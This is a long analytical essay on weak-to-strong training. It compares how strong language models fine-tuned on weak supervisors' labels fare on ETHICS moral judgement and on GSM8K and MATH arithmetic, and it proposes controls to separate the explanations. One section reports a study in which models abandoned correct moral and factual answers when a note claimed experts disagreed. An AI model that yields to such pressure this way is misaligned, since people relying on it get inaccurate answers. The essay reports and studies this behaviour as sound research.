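One way to allow for this is to measure how much of the supervisor's advantage over guessing each student lost. Guessing gives about 50% on ETHICS and close to 0% on GSM8K. The ETHICS students lost between 19% and 64% of this advantage. On GSM8K, the student supervised by Mistral 7B lost 21%, and the others lost nothing. The results are still worse on ETHICS, but by this measure the one loss on GSM8K is similar to the smallest loss on ETHICS.

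### Matching wrong answers mean different things

Guo and Yang did not report agreement on errors, and the figures for the two tasks would not have been directly comparable if they had. Two models that are both wrong always give the same answer on ETHICS but can give different numbers on GSM8K.

On ETHICS, a student that has become worse in general can therefore look like one that copies. The Llama 3 student with 33.1% errors on ETHICS would repeat about 33% of its supervisor's errors by chance, while the ceiling model, with 13.5% errors, would repeat about 14%. The difference of nearly 20 points could arise without any copying. A better test would compare the student's error rate on items the supervisor got wrong with its error rate on items the supervisor got right. If both were 33%, there would be no sign of copying. If they were 70% and 29%, there would be, provided the ceiling model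 didn't show a similar difference. (Some items are simply harder for every model.)

On GSM8K, matching wrong numbers are much stronger evidence of copying. Suppose the wrong answers to each problem are spread evenly over 20 plausible numbers. Two unrelated models that are both wrong would then give the same number only 5% of the time. Common mistakes would raise this rate. In the pencil problem, for example, many solvers might subtract the 14 pupils from the 48 pencils and answer 34. Researchers would therefore still need the ceiling model for comparison.

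A low match rate is weaker evidence that no copying took place. A student could learn to misread problems the way its supervisor does and still get a different answer. A sample problem from Cobbe and colleagues asks how much food three German Shepherds and two bulldogs eat in a week. Their 6-billion- and 175-billion-parameter models both counted only one German Shepherd, but they made different mistakes about the bulldogs and answered 49 and 56 kilograms. The right answer was 147. Neither model had learned from the other, but a supervisor and its student could also share one mistake and differ on another.

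If any two wrong answers counted as a match, even unrelated models would agree on most of these GSM8K problems. Two models that solved 5.8% and 6.2% of them, as Llama 2 7B and its 13B student did, would agree on about 89%.

### Have newer models repeated the comparison?

A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 study in which newer models get the same naive training on both moral judgement and arithmetic. The closest results cover only one of the two tasks or use a different kind of training.

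Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tested weak-to-strong training on mathematics. Their weakest mathematics supervisor, Qwen3 1.7B, scored 4.3% on problems from AIME, a difficult school competition. Its students trained on its answers to other competition problems.

| Student | Before training | After training on weak answers | After training on correct answers | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.9% | 82% |
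| Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 27.4% | 94% |

PGR here is calculated from the accuracies. The study's own "recovery" score uses the untrained student as its baseline instead of the supervisor, and gives 72.5% and 83.5%. Both students improved a lot, even though their supervisor was about as inaccurate on its test as Llama 2 7B was on GSM8K. But Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained them with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the student generates its own solutions and learns from the rewards they receive. This is quite different from fine-tuning a student to write the supervisor's answer, so the results don't show how newer models would respond to Guo and Yang's training.

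The more recent *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* found that naive students often ended up worse than their supervisors when the kind of data changed. The tasks were image classification, text classification and preference alignment, so the study has no direct equivalent of the contrast between ETHICS and GSM8K.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) used labels that the models generated themselves on ETHICS, instead of labels from weak supervisors. On commonsense morality, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% for a later version of Mistral 7B. The starting scores are close to those of Guo and Yang's students after naive training, although the models and prompts were not identical. Their students may therefore have gained very little from the weak labels, but confirming this would require testing the same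 models before training.

A repeat with today's strongest models would also have to avoid the small-gap problem. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) reports that, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 reaches 94.6% accuracy on ETHICS questions and Claude Sonnet 4 reaches 93.7%. With scores this high, researchers would need a much weaker supervisor, or harder moral questions on which people still agree.

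## Why can moral judgement go badly?

Guo and Yang's general explanation for the weakness of naive training is that the student learns from the supervisor's answers and so tends to inherit their errors. This can't fully explain their ETHICS results, because all four students did worse than their supervisors, and copying alone can't cause that.

At least five other explanations are possible. The gap to the ceiling may have been too small, the supervisor may have been guessing on the long stories, or its errors may have followed surface cues. The labels may also record a crowd's verdict that differs from the student's own judgement, or the student may have learned to justify wrong verdicts. Guo and Yang didn't set out to separate these explanations, so all five are hypotheses, but their figures and other studies together rule out some versions.

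### Was the gap to the ceiling too small?

If a small gap were the cause, other tasks with equally small gaps should go equally badly. HellaSwag is a good comparison because Guo and Yang used the same models and training settings for it, and its gaps are almost the same size. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

| Supervisor → student | Gap to ceiling, ETHICS | Gap to ceiling, HellaSwag | Student's lead, ETHICS | Student's lead, HellaSwag |
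|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 13B | 5.2 | 5.4 | −11.8 | +1.1 |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | 10.8 | 10.1 | −5.6 | +4.1 |
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 3 8B | 7.5 | 9.0 | −18.5 | −1.5 |
| Mistral 7B → Llama 3 8B | −2.9 | −0.3 | −22.5 | −2.8 |

Relative to their supervisors, the students did 10 to 20 points worse on ETHICS than on HellaSwag. So the small gap explains why the PGR values look extreme, but not why accuracy fell.

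The supervisors were also about equally accurate on the two tasks (Llama 2 7B scored 79.0% on ETHICS and 80.1% on HellaSwag, and Mistral 7B scored 89.4% on both), so the share of wrong labels doesn't explain the difference either. These accuracies are not quite equivalent, however, because guessing gives 50% on ETHICS and 25% on HellaSwag. Llama 2 7B had covered 58% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score on ETHICS and 73% on HellaSwag.

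Researchers could test this directly by widening the gap, training the ETHICS supervisor on fewer correct labels while keeping the same student. If the student still scored below the weaker supervisor, the size of the gap would not be the cause.

### Was the supervisor guessing on long stories?

The long Reddit stories are harder than the one- or two-sentence scenarios, and a small model might do little better than chance on them. Overall accuracy would hide this if the short scenarios were easy enough.

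Guo and Yang don't report scores for short and long stories separately, but the overall scores set a minimum for how well the supervisors did on the long ones. If Llama 2 7B had guessed on every long story, it could have reached its 79.0% only if at least 58% of the test items were short and it got all of those right. For Mistral 7B, at least 79% of the items would have to be short. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* says the dataset contains about 10,000 short scenarios and 11,000 long ones. If the test set has the same mix, Llama 2 7B got at least 60% of the long stories right, and Mistral 7B at least 80%. Mistral 7B was therefore probably well above chance on the long stories, yet its student had the largest loss.

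Guessing also wouldn't cause this failure, because it adds noise to the labels without teaching the student a false rule.

A supervisor that favours one verdict when it is unsure would do more damage. If it nearly always cleared the narrator of a long story, almost all its errors on long stories would be on those where readers condemned the narrator, and the student could learn the same leniency. Rodionov and colleagues found this kind of bias in GPT-4 in 2023. It agreed with the forum on 80% of the stories where readers cleared the narrator, but on only 50% of those where readers condemned the narrator. The sample was small, so the size of the difference is very uncertain, and GPT-4 is not one of Guo and Yang's supervisors.

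This hypothesis is easy to test. The dataset marks each item as short or long, and Guo and Yang used that mark to choose the prompt. Reporting accuracy for the four combinations of length and verdict would show where the students' accuracy fell and whether the supervisors had the same bias.

### Did the errors follow surface cues?

A weak model may judge a scenario by a few striking words. Rodionov and colleagues quote a pair of scenarios from ETHICS in which the narrator paints a room red, using Alex's favourite paint in one and Alex's blood in the other. A model that labels every scenario mentioning blood as immoral would label both correctly, but it would also label giving blood at a hospital as immoral.

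The hypothesis predicts that students repeat the supervisor's errors where a cue misleads and correct most of the others. It can also explain why a student does worse than its supervisor. If the supervisor condemns 60% of the innocent scenarios that mention blood, the student may learn to condemn all of them.

This kind of exaggeration can at most double the supervisor's error rate, because it happens only where the supervisor is wrong more than half the time. Mistral 7B was wrong on 10.6% of test items. If it was about as accurate on the stories it labelled for training, exaggerating its errors could make a student wrong on up to 21.2%. The Llama 3 student was wrong on 33.1%, so at least 11.9 points of its error rate would have to come from something else.

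For Llama 2 7B, which was wrong on 21.0% of items, the limit is 42%. All three of its students stayed below it, with error rates of 26.6% to 39.5%. But a student could get close to the limit only if almost all of the supervisor's errors were in groups where the supervisor was wrong just slightly more often than right, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

The pairs of similar scenarios with opposite labels make surface cues less useful in ETHICS. The dataset's creators also used adversarial filtration, which removes items that models can solve with such cues, to make the cues less common in the test data. Cues may therefore work better on the training stories than on the test stories, and a student that relied on them could match its weak labels well and still do badly on the test. However, the supervisor and the ceiling model did much better on the same test.

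Researchers could test whether surface cues are responsible by training a classifier to predict, using only word counts, which items the supervisor gets wrong. If surface cues are responsible, the student should repeat many of the errors the classifier predicts and few of the others. The ceiling model should not show the same difference.

### Do the labels record someone else's judgement?

A label in ETHICS records what a group of people thought. A student might score badly because it has sensible moral views that differ from theirs, even if it learned nothing from the supervisor. If so, the student's "errors" should mostly be ones it made before training, and many should occur on long stories where the forum was harsh.

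GPT-4's lower agreement with condemning verdicts fits this prediction, and so does the effect of the question's wording on its scores. On long stories, GPT-4 agreed with the labels 60% of the time when Rodionov and colleagues asked whether the narrator was an "asshole", and 78% when they asked whether the narrator did the right or the wrong thing. But the first wording is the forum's own. If GPT-4's only mistake were to apply someone else's standard, the forum's question should have brought its answers closer to the forum's. The sample is also so small that even an 18-point difference might be chance.

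The results with correct labels are stronger evidence against the hypothesis. The ceiling models reached 84% to 90% on ETHICS, so the strong models could learn the crowd's standard from accurate labels. The 2026 experiments on eliciting moral values without outside labels also count against the hypothesis. In those experiments, a model very similar to the Llama 3 student reached 86% by training on labels it had generated itself, so its own judgement can't have differed much from the crowd's.

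The hypothesis may still explain some of the last 10% to 15% of errors. To find out how many, researchers could show new annotators the stories where the trained student disagrees with the dataset, without telling them either verdict. If the annotators often sided with the student, that would mean the test understates the student's accuracy.

### Is moral judgement harder to learn, or easier to sway?

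The explanations so far concern particular supervisors and labels, but moral labels may be poorly suited to this kind of training in general.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, compared moral classification with sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether a text is positive or negative. The moral task was to identify which "moral foundation" a situation involves, a category from psychology such as care, fairness, loyalty or authority. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 7,500 examples from each of two collections of everyday situations, SocialChem and MIC. The model did much better on the moral training examples than on new ones, and this gap was far larger than for sentiment. In some moral runs, training accuracy approached 100% within a few epochs, so the model could fit the labels but didn't learn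 a rule that carried over to new examples.

More training data barely helped with moral judgement. When Liu and colleagues simplified the moral tasks to two classes and gradually enlarged the training set, accuracy on new sentiment examples kept improving, but accuracy on new moral examples improved only slightly for MIC and not at all for SocialChem.

They attribute this to a mismatch between what texts mean and how they are judged morally. Throwing a child out of his own birthday party and hiding a cannabis habit from one's mother have little in common in meaning, but both are labelled as subverting authority. There is no obvious reason for a model that groups texts by meaning to put these two together.

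If this is right, it would weaken one way students correct their supervisors' errors. In Lang and colleagues' theory, a student overrules a wrong label because similar inputs mostly have correct ones. When situations with the same label look different, a mislabelled one may have few similar examples with correct labels. ETHICS adds the opposite problem, because many of its short scenarios closely resemble another scenario with the opposite label, and a student that judges both the same way must get one wrong.

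Liu and colleagues also examined Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning them to write moral judgements. In at least 97% of test cases, the models were more likely to give a new situation the same verdict as a training example if they represented the two situations similarly. If similarity and verdict were unrelated, this would happen in about half of cases. Wrong labels would presumably spread to similar situations in the same way.

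However, all the labels in this study were correct, and naming a moral foundation is a different task from deciding whether someone did wrong. The two-class version is also rather artificial, since for SocialChem it separates loyalty from all the other foundations combined. If moral judgement were simply too hard to learn from labels, Guo and Yang's ceiling models would have failed too.

A second study, *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026), tested pressure instead of training. It gave nine models factual questions and questions from four parts of ETHICS, including commonsense morality, then repeated each question with a note claiming that experts or most respondents favoured one of the two answers. On factual questions, the rate at which models changed wrong answers to right ones was on average 1.58 times the rate at which they changed right answers to wrong ones. On moral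 questions, the ratio was 1.04, so models gave way about as often when the note was wrong as when it was right.

By analogy, a student might accept wrong moral labels as readily as correct ones, while its knowledge of facts would help it resist wrong factual labels. But the moral result has a serious problem, because the models did no better than chance on the moral questions before any pressure. The nine models were right 50.3% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 48.6%. If a model's first answer is unrelated to the label, whether a change counts as a correction or a mistake is also random, so the ratio will be close to 1 regardless of the model's moral views.

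These scores are also hard to reconcile with GPT-4's much higher ones in 2023. Kim and Flanigan checked whether ambiguous questions were the cause by keeping only those on which at least seven of the nine models had agreed. The ratio stayed close to 1, but their counts imply that the models were right on only about 51% of these questions too. If models agree with each other but match the labels no better than chance, they may all be favouring the option in one position, or the questions may not have conveyed what the labels mean. The moral ratio is very weak evidence until someone explains the baseline.

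To test the general hypothesis properly, researchers would have to hold the other features constant. They could build a moral and a factual dataset with texts of similar length and two possible answers, and check that ceiling models are equally accurate on both. They could then flip the same share of labels in each dataset and compare how much the students' accuracy drops.

### Did students learn to justify wrong verdicts?

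If the weak labels included the brief explanations that Guo and Yang requested in their prompts, a student would have been trained to justify the supervisor's wrong verdicts as well as to give them.

The loss function could make this worse. It averages over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer. If the verdict is one token and the explanation is 40, the verdict contributes only about 2% of the loss, and the student is mostly trained to explain things the way the supervisor does. It might then learn little about verdicts from any of the labels, right or wrong. This would fit the Llama 3 students' scores, which are close to those of the similar Llama 3.1 model before any training on ETHICS.

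Kim and Flanigan provide some indirect evidence from 500 cases in which a model, asked to reason briefly before answering, gave up a correct answer under pressure. On moral questions, the reasoning went wrong in 81.6% of cases, typically because the model worked the suggestion into its argument. On factual questions, the reasoning went wrong in 62.8% of cases, and in another 34.8% the model reached the right answer in its reasoning but then gave the wrong one. Moral arguments may therefore be easier to adapt to a given verdict. But the doubts about the moral baseline apply here too, since some of the reasoning counted as flawed may have been reasonable. These models also reasoned before answering, whereas Guo and Yang's students gave the verdict first, so an explanation could affect their verdicts only through training.

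Even correct reasons don't reliably help. Liu and colleagues trained models to write a general moral rule before each judgement. On SocialChem, this brought Mistral 7B's judgements much closer to the reference answers but moved Llama 3 8B's slightly further away. On MIC, both models did slightly worse.

There are two good reasons to doubt that explanations caused the failure. First, the prompts for HellaSwag and MMLU also include a request for an explanation, and six of the eight students on those tasks beat their supervisors. Second, ETHICS contains only verdicts, so supervisors trained on it for three epochs may have learned to give a bare verdict even when prompted for an explanation. The students would then have had no explanations to learn.

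To test whether the supervisor's explanations are responsible, researchers could train one student on its verdicts alone and another on the same verdicts with explanations. If only the second student did worse than the supervisor, the explanations would be the cause.

### Results on other value-laden tasks

If moral content itself caused the failure, the same failure should appear in other experiments with moral or value-laden labels. Most of the available results don't show it, but few of those experiments are close equivalents.

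OpenAI's 2023 experiments included the four other parts of ETHICS (justice, duties, virtues and well-being), but the graphs don't name the datasets, so readers can't tell whether the results on these four were among the better or the worse ones.

EleutherAI tested models on the same four parts but left out three, on which every model had an area under the ROC curve above 0.999. The supervisor therefore made almost no errors to copy on those three. The fourth had a positive PGR, one favourable result on moral labels, though it came from training with a confidence loss.

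The near-perfect scores are a little suspicious. GPT-4, without fine-tuning, judged 96% of individual justice items and 92.5% of individual duty items correctly in 2023, and EleutherAI's supervisor had only half a billion parameters. Fine-tuning may explain the difference, but so might a pattern in the data that reveals the answer. Rodionov and colleagues noticed one such pattern in the well-being part, where the test set lists the situations in each pair in order of preference, so they shuffled the pairs before testing GPT-4. It is unknown whether anything similar affected EleutherAI's results.

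In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) report gains on three tasks chosen for their relevance to real alignment work. They used GPT-1 and two sizes of GPT-2, which were already very old in 2024, and trained for three epochs with early stopping.

| Task | What the model does | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
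| Safety (higher is better) | Decides whether a prompt is safe or unsafe | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.18 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | Continues a piece of text without becoming offensive | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.63 |

The PGR for toxicity is calculated here from the scores, because the 0.373 that Ye and colleagues print is the share of the gap that the student did not recover. On the legal task, models had to decide whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. Ye and colleagues show these results only as a graph and describe a noticeable improvement over the supervisor.

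These tasks involve less moral judgement than their names suggest. Relevance to a privacy question isn't a moral matter, and an automatic tool scored the toxicity of the text. The safety task is the closest to ETHICS because it has two possible answers and a clear connection to harm. But its 6,421 unsafe prompts came mainly from two existing collections, while ChatGPT wrote safe prompts to make up a shortage, so a model could partly rely on differences in style between the sources. The student improved by only 2.5 points, and Ye and colleagues don't report how often it repeated its supervisor's errors. In one example they describe, supervisor and student both failed to recognise an unsafe prompt.

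The study is still a useful counterexample, because training on harm-related labels didn't make these students worse than their supervisors. Another is the set of reward-modelling experiments from 2023, where students usually recovered some of the gap, though not much.

### Ethics, the dataset or the training format?

The best evidence comes from Guo and Yang's attempt to improve their own results. They showed the supervisor the answer options in different orders and kept the half of the items it answered most consistently. They then trained new students on the filtered labels, using the same amount of data as before.

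| Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Naive student | Student with filtered labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 13B | 79.0% | 67.2% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | 79.0% | 73.4% | 81.6% |
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 3 8B | 79.0% | 60.5% | 80.4% |
| Mistral 7B → Llama 3 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 82.9% |

Three of the four students now beat their supervisor, even though the task, the supervisors and the student models were the same and the test still covered both short and long stories. This suggests that the earlier failure was not inherent to moral judgement.

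But filtering changed more than the number of wrong labels. It may have removed mostly long stories, and the new students also saw the options in more than one order. Order could matter a great deal on a question with two answers. If an unsure supervisor tends to pick whichever option comes first, a fixed order biases its labels towards one verdict, and the student can learn that bias. Training on both orders largely cancels it out. Guo and Yang's other method, which gives inconsistent answers less weight rather than removing them, also used varied orders. It raised accuracy to between 70.6% and 76.4% at the original data size, so part of the improvement may not depend on discarding doubtful items.

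The failure probably has little to do with ethics in general. Features of this dataset may well have contributed, especially its long stories and its near-identical scenarios with opposite verdicts. The largest losses more likely came from the training format, because the student supervised by Mistral 7B made many more errors than copying or exaggerating its supervisor's errors could explain. But this inference rests on one set of unrepeated runs, and it doesn't identify which part of the format caused the losses.

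A control with artificial errors would test whether the format is the cause. Researchers could take the correct ETHICS labels, flip 10.6% of them at random to match Mistral 7B's error rate, and train Llama 3 8B on the result in the same way. Random errors at that rate should do little harm, so if accuracy still fell to about 67%, the format would be the cause. If accuracy stayed near the ceiling of 86.5%, the cause would have to be something in the supervisor's answers.

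## Does arithmetic reasoning protect the student from copying?

Arithmetic reasoning protects the student from only some kinds of copying. When the label is a worked solution, training gives the student little incentive to learn the wrong answer itself, and in most experiments on mathematics, naively trained students do at least slightly better than their supervisors. But they also learn to reason and write like the supervisor, which can make them far less accurate than the same models given a few examples in the prompt and no training.

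### What a worked solution changes

On arithmetic problems, unlike yes-or-no questions, a student and its supervisor can both be wrong and still disagree.

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) includes figures that show how rarely a student repeated its supervisor's wrong answers. The student was Llama 2 70B and one supervisor was Gemma 2B, which got 5,356 of 6,000 MATH training questions wrong. Before any fine-tuning, the student answered the same questions with four of Gemma's solutions in its prompt, and the two models gave the same answer to only 448. Even if Gemma was wrong on all 448, the student shared at most about 8% of its errors. The same calculation for Mistral 7B, another supervisor, gives at most about 11%.

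The steps of a solution also constrain each other. If a supervisor writes 2 × 10 = 25, the student can detect the error. Such errors also differ from one problem to the next, so they tend to cancel out over many examples. A strong student may already be able to solve the problem, and then the solutions only have to show it what kind of answer to write.

However, a worked solution gives the student much more to imitate than a verdict does, because naive training rewards the student for predicting every token.

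### One flawed solution in training

Yang and colleagues give an example problem in which Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak supervisor left out the doubling and answered 10 + 5 = 15, but the right answer is 2 × 10 + 5 = 25.

During fine-tuning, the student sees the question and the supervisor's solution up to a certain point, and has to predict what comes next. The loss for a solution of *T* tokens is

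loss = −(1/*T*) · Σ log *p*(next token | question and the supervisor's earlier tokens)

The probabilities below are hypothetical. They describe a student that would normally solve this problem correctly.

| Next part of the supervisor's solution | Probability the student gives it | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| "John has" | 50% | 0.69 |
| "10 + 5" | 4% | 3.22 |
| "= 15" | 99% | 0.01 |
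| "The answer is" | 60% | 0.51 |
| "15" | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The wrong number, 15, adds almost nothing to the loss because it is the correct continuation after 10 + 5. Nearly three-quarters of the loss comes from the faulty step, and most of the rest comes from wording. If the label were just "15", all of the loss would come from the wrong number, and the student would have to learn to produce it directly from the question.

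Changing the number in the problem would reveal what the student had learned. If Bob has 30 roommates, the right answer is 65.

| What the student copied | Its answer to the new problem | Effect on other problems |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 15 | Little, since 15 is rarely useful elsewhere |
| The faulty step | 30 + 5 = 35 | Errors wherever a problem contains a similar phrase |
| Only the length and style | 2 × 30 + 5 = 65, in one short line | Errors on longer problems that need more working |

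The more predictable the faulty step is, the more the student copies it. The student learns to ignore "twice" if the supervisor ignores it in most problems, but not if the supervisor does so only occasionally. Checking the steps against each other can't catch this error, because 10 + 5 is 15. The student would have to check the solution against the question.

Length and style are probably the easiest for the student to copy, because they are similar in all the supervisor's solutions, including the correct ones. A student that learns to write shorter solutions may also solve fewer problems, because a language model does part of its calculation by writing out steps.

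*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* compares training on worked solutions with training on bare answers on GSM8K. With worked solutions, the supervisor scored 74.8%, the naive student 75.2% and the ceiling model 80.4%. With bare answers, the scores were 14.6%, 13.6% and 30.9%. The paper concludes that worked solutions are essential for students to outperform their supervisors. They clearly raise the accuracy of all three models, but the student led its supervisor by only 0.4 points with worked solutions and trailed by 1.0 with bare answers. With about 1,300 test problems, either difference could be due to chance. The paper also contains reporting errors. The caption names Deepseek models although the worked-solution scores are those of Llama 3, and the bare-answer figures for MATH repeat two of the GSM8K scores and don't produce the stated PGR.

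The result fits Guo and Yang's GSM8K experiments, where students had to give their numerical answer before any working and scored only 5.9% to 9.2%.

### Naive training on GSM8K and MATH

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three supervisors (Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B) on correct solutions to half the questions. The supervisors then wrote solutions to the other half (7,000 questions from GSM8K and 6,000 from MATH). The 2025 overfitting study used the same questions with newer models, and its supervisors were ready-made chat models, used without further fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in percent. The Llama 2 70B ceilings and some of its MATH scores are calculated from the PGRs that Yang and colleagues report.

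| Dataset | Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Naive student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B → Llama 2 70B | 25.2 | 29.0 | 72.0 | 8% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 70B | 33.8 | 42.4 | 72.0 | 22% |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B → Llama 2 70B | 59.5 | 61.3 | 72.0 | 15% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B → Llama 3 70B | 74.8 | 75.2 | 80.4 | 7% |
| GSM8K | Deepseek 7B → Deepseek 67B | 48.4 | 62.4 | 75.7 | 51% |
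| MATH | Gemma 2B → Llama 2 70B | 11.6 | 10.0 | 17.8 | −26% |
| MATH | Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 70B | 4.4 | 5.8 | 17.8 | 10% |
| MATH | Mistral 7B → Llama 2 70B | 13.6 | 14.4 | 17.8 | 19% |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B → Llama 3 70B | 23.8 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 36% |
| MATH | Deepseek 7B → Deepseek 67B | 11.4 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 66% |

The student did better than its supervisor in nine of the ten cases, although several of the leads are tiny. The one loss, with Gemma on MATH, is eight problems out of 500 and could be due to chance. The losses on ETHICS commonsense morality were much larger, at 6 to 22 points.

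But most of the PGRs are low, and neither study counts how often the trained student gave the supervisor's wrong number. To find out what held the students back, we have to look at what they could do without the weak labels and what happened when researchers changed one part of the labels at a time.

### Existing ability and learned labels

Llama 2 70B is a base model, so it had not been trained to answer questions in a set format. When Yang and colleagues only prompted it to think step by step, it solved 18.4% of the GSM8K problems. The table shows its results when they added solutions from Gemma, or solutions the student had written itself after seeing a few of Gemma's.

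| What the student received | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Only an instruction to think step by step | 18.4% |
| Four of Gemma's solutions in the prompt | 56.5% |
| Fine-tuning on all of Gemma's solutions | 29.0% |
| Fine-tuning on those of Gemma's solutions with correct answers | 46.4% |
| Fine-tuning on all of its own solutions | 58.6% |
| Fine-tuning on those of its own solutions with correct answers | 63.9% |

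Four examples from a supervisor that is right only a quarter of the time raised the student's accuracy by 38 points. Four examples can't teach a model arithmetic, especially when most of the supervisor's answers are wrong, so the student must already have had most of the ability and needed only to be shown the task. Fine-tuning on 7,000 examples from the same supervisor produced a much worse result than showing the student four.

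This student still has a positive PGR because it beat Gemma by four points. Its score was either 11 points higher or 27 points lower than before training, depending on whether the earlier test included examples.

Gemma's wrong answers explain only part of the student's loss in accuracy. Training only on Gemma's correct solutions raised accuracy from 29.0% to 46.4%, but the student still scored 10 points lower than it did with four examples in the prompt and no training.

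Yang and colleagues also trained students on the questions where supervisor and student had reached the same final answer. One student was trained on the supervisor's solutions and another on solutions the student model had written itself. The two sets had the same questions and final answers and differed only in reasoning and writing. The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether every step was correct in up to 1,000 solutions from each set.

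| Supervisor | Accuracy after training on supervisor's solutions | Accuracy after training on own solutions | Supervisor's solutions with no faulty step | Own solutions with no faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 42.9% | 59.2% | 73.1% | 73.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7% | 61.7% | 72.5% | 76.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.0% | 65.4% | 80.1% | 77.9% |

With Gemma as supervisor, the choice of who wrote the solutions made a 16-point difference, although the two sets had almost the same share of faultless solutions. Faulty steps therefore can't explain much of the gap, and most of it is probably due to length, layout or wording. Yang and colleagues suggest that models learn more easily from solutions close to what they would write themselves. With Mistral, the most accurate supervisor, the difference disappeared.

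Faulty steps were still common. The final answers in these sets were right 88% to 92% of the time, so about 12% to 17% of the supervisors' solutions must have reached the right answer despite at least one mistake. Checking only the final answers would leave those mistakes in the training data.

### Students that got worse than before

Most weak-to-strong studies compare the student with its supervisor. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) argue that this test is too easy, and that training has succeeded only if the student also beats an untrained copy of itself.

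They used the solutions that Yang and colleagues had collected from Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B. Their students were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, both long surpassed. Both were finished chat models that could already answer mathematical questions in an ordinary format, so they had much less to gain than Llama 2 70B from being shown the task. GPT-4o compared each response with the answer key and gave a point only if both the reasoning and the final answer matched.

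Naive training failed this test for GPT-3.5-Turbo with all three supervisors, on both GSM8K and MATH. In many cases the trained model was substantially less accurate than the untrained one.

Somerstep and colleagues then had the student rewrite the labels before training. They put a few of the supervisor's solutions in the prompt (three for GSM8K and two for MATH), asked the student to solve the remaining training questions, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the student on those solutions. This made GPT-3.5-Turbo more accurate than the untrained model. For GPT-4o-mini, rewriting was also better than naive training, but the gains over the untrained model were small.

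Fine-tuning itself is unlikely to have caused the damage in this comparison, since both students went through the same kind of training. The harm must have come from something in the supervisors' solutions. Wrong answers, faulty steps or style could each be responsible, because rewriting changed all three at once. The grading is also somewhat uncertain, as GPT-4o may have rejected correct solutions whose reasoning differed from the key.

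Their theory explains why rewriting could help. It treats the strong model as a mixture of behaviours, one of which is the desired one, and represents each behaviour as a linear function. Let *W* be the squared error due to the supervisor's bias, *S* the squared error of the untrained student on the desired task, and *η* the strength with which training holds the student near its starting point. After naive training,

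student error ≥ *W*/(1 + *η*)² + *S*·*η*²/(1 + *η*)² + a further term that is never negative

The student inherits the supervisor's bias in full when *η* is zero and hardly changes when *η* is very large. If *W* and *S* are both 0.2, the error is at least 0.1 when *η* is 1, and no value of *η* brings it to zero.

Rewriting avoids this because the supervisor's examples only need to show which behaviour people want, and the student supplies the content. In the theory, the chance of picking the wrong behaviour falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. This requires that the student already has the desired ability and that the supervisor's errors don't resemble any of the student's other behaviours. The second condition fails if the student recognises the examples as a weak model's work and continues in the same way.

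The difference between task and content is easier to see in a test outside mathematics. Somerstep and colleagues had weak models answer 100 general questions in the voice of a pirate, then trained strong models on the answers. One of the weak models, Falcon 7B, named the wrong lead actor in a film about Billy the Kid. GPT-3.5-Turbo kept the pirate voice when it rewrote that answer, but named the right actor.

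GPT-4o then scored the trained students for content and style on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and 100 from AlpacaEval, which tests general helpfulness. Naive students learned the style, but their content scores fell well below the untrained model's, and fell further with worse supervisors. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", one naive student promised in pirate style to help but listed none. The supervisor's mistake about the film can't have taught it to do that, so it looks more like the copied style displaced the content than like the student copied an error. Students trained on rewritten labels had content scores close to or above the untrained model's.

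### Filtering out wrong solutions

If wrong answers vary widely, agreement between two solutions is evidence that both are right. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors. When they agree on a question with two possible answers, they are right 69% of the time. If wrong answers are instead spread evenly over 20 numbers, they are right 98% of the time when they agree.

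Yang and colleagues kept only the questions where the supervisor's answer matched the one the student gave after seeing four weak solutions. They trained the student on both models' solutions to these questions and repeated the process once on GSM8K.

In a second stage, the student solved each training question ten times. If at least six solutions had the same answer, Yang and colleagues treated that answer as correct. They then trained the student to prefer a solution with that answer over one without it, always using the supervisor's solution as one of the two. In the roommates problem, the student learned to prefer its own solution, ending in 25, to the supervisor's wrong one, ending in 15. With Llama 2 7B as the original supervisor, this method reached 66% accuracy. When both solutions in each pair came from the student, accuracy stayed at about 62%.

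The 2025 study filters by the supervisor's consistency instead. The supervisor solves each question ten times, and the question stays in the training set only if the most common answer appears often enough, for example in seven solutions out of ten. After training on these questions, the student solves the discarded ones, and the study applies the same kind of filter to its answers. A fresh copy of the strong model then learns from both sets.

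| Dataset | Supervisor → student | Naive | After first stage | After second stage | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B → Llama 2 70B | 29.0 | 56.0 | 64.5 | 72.0 |
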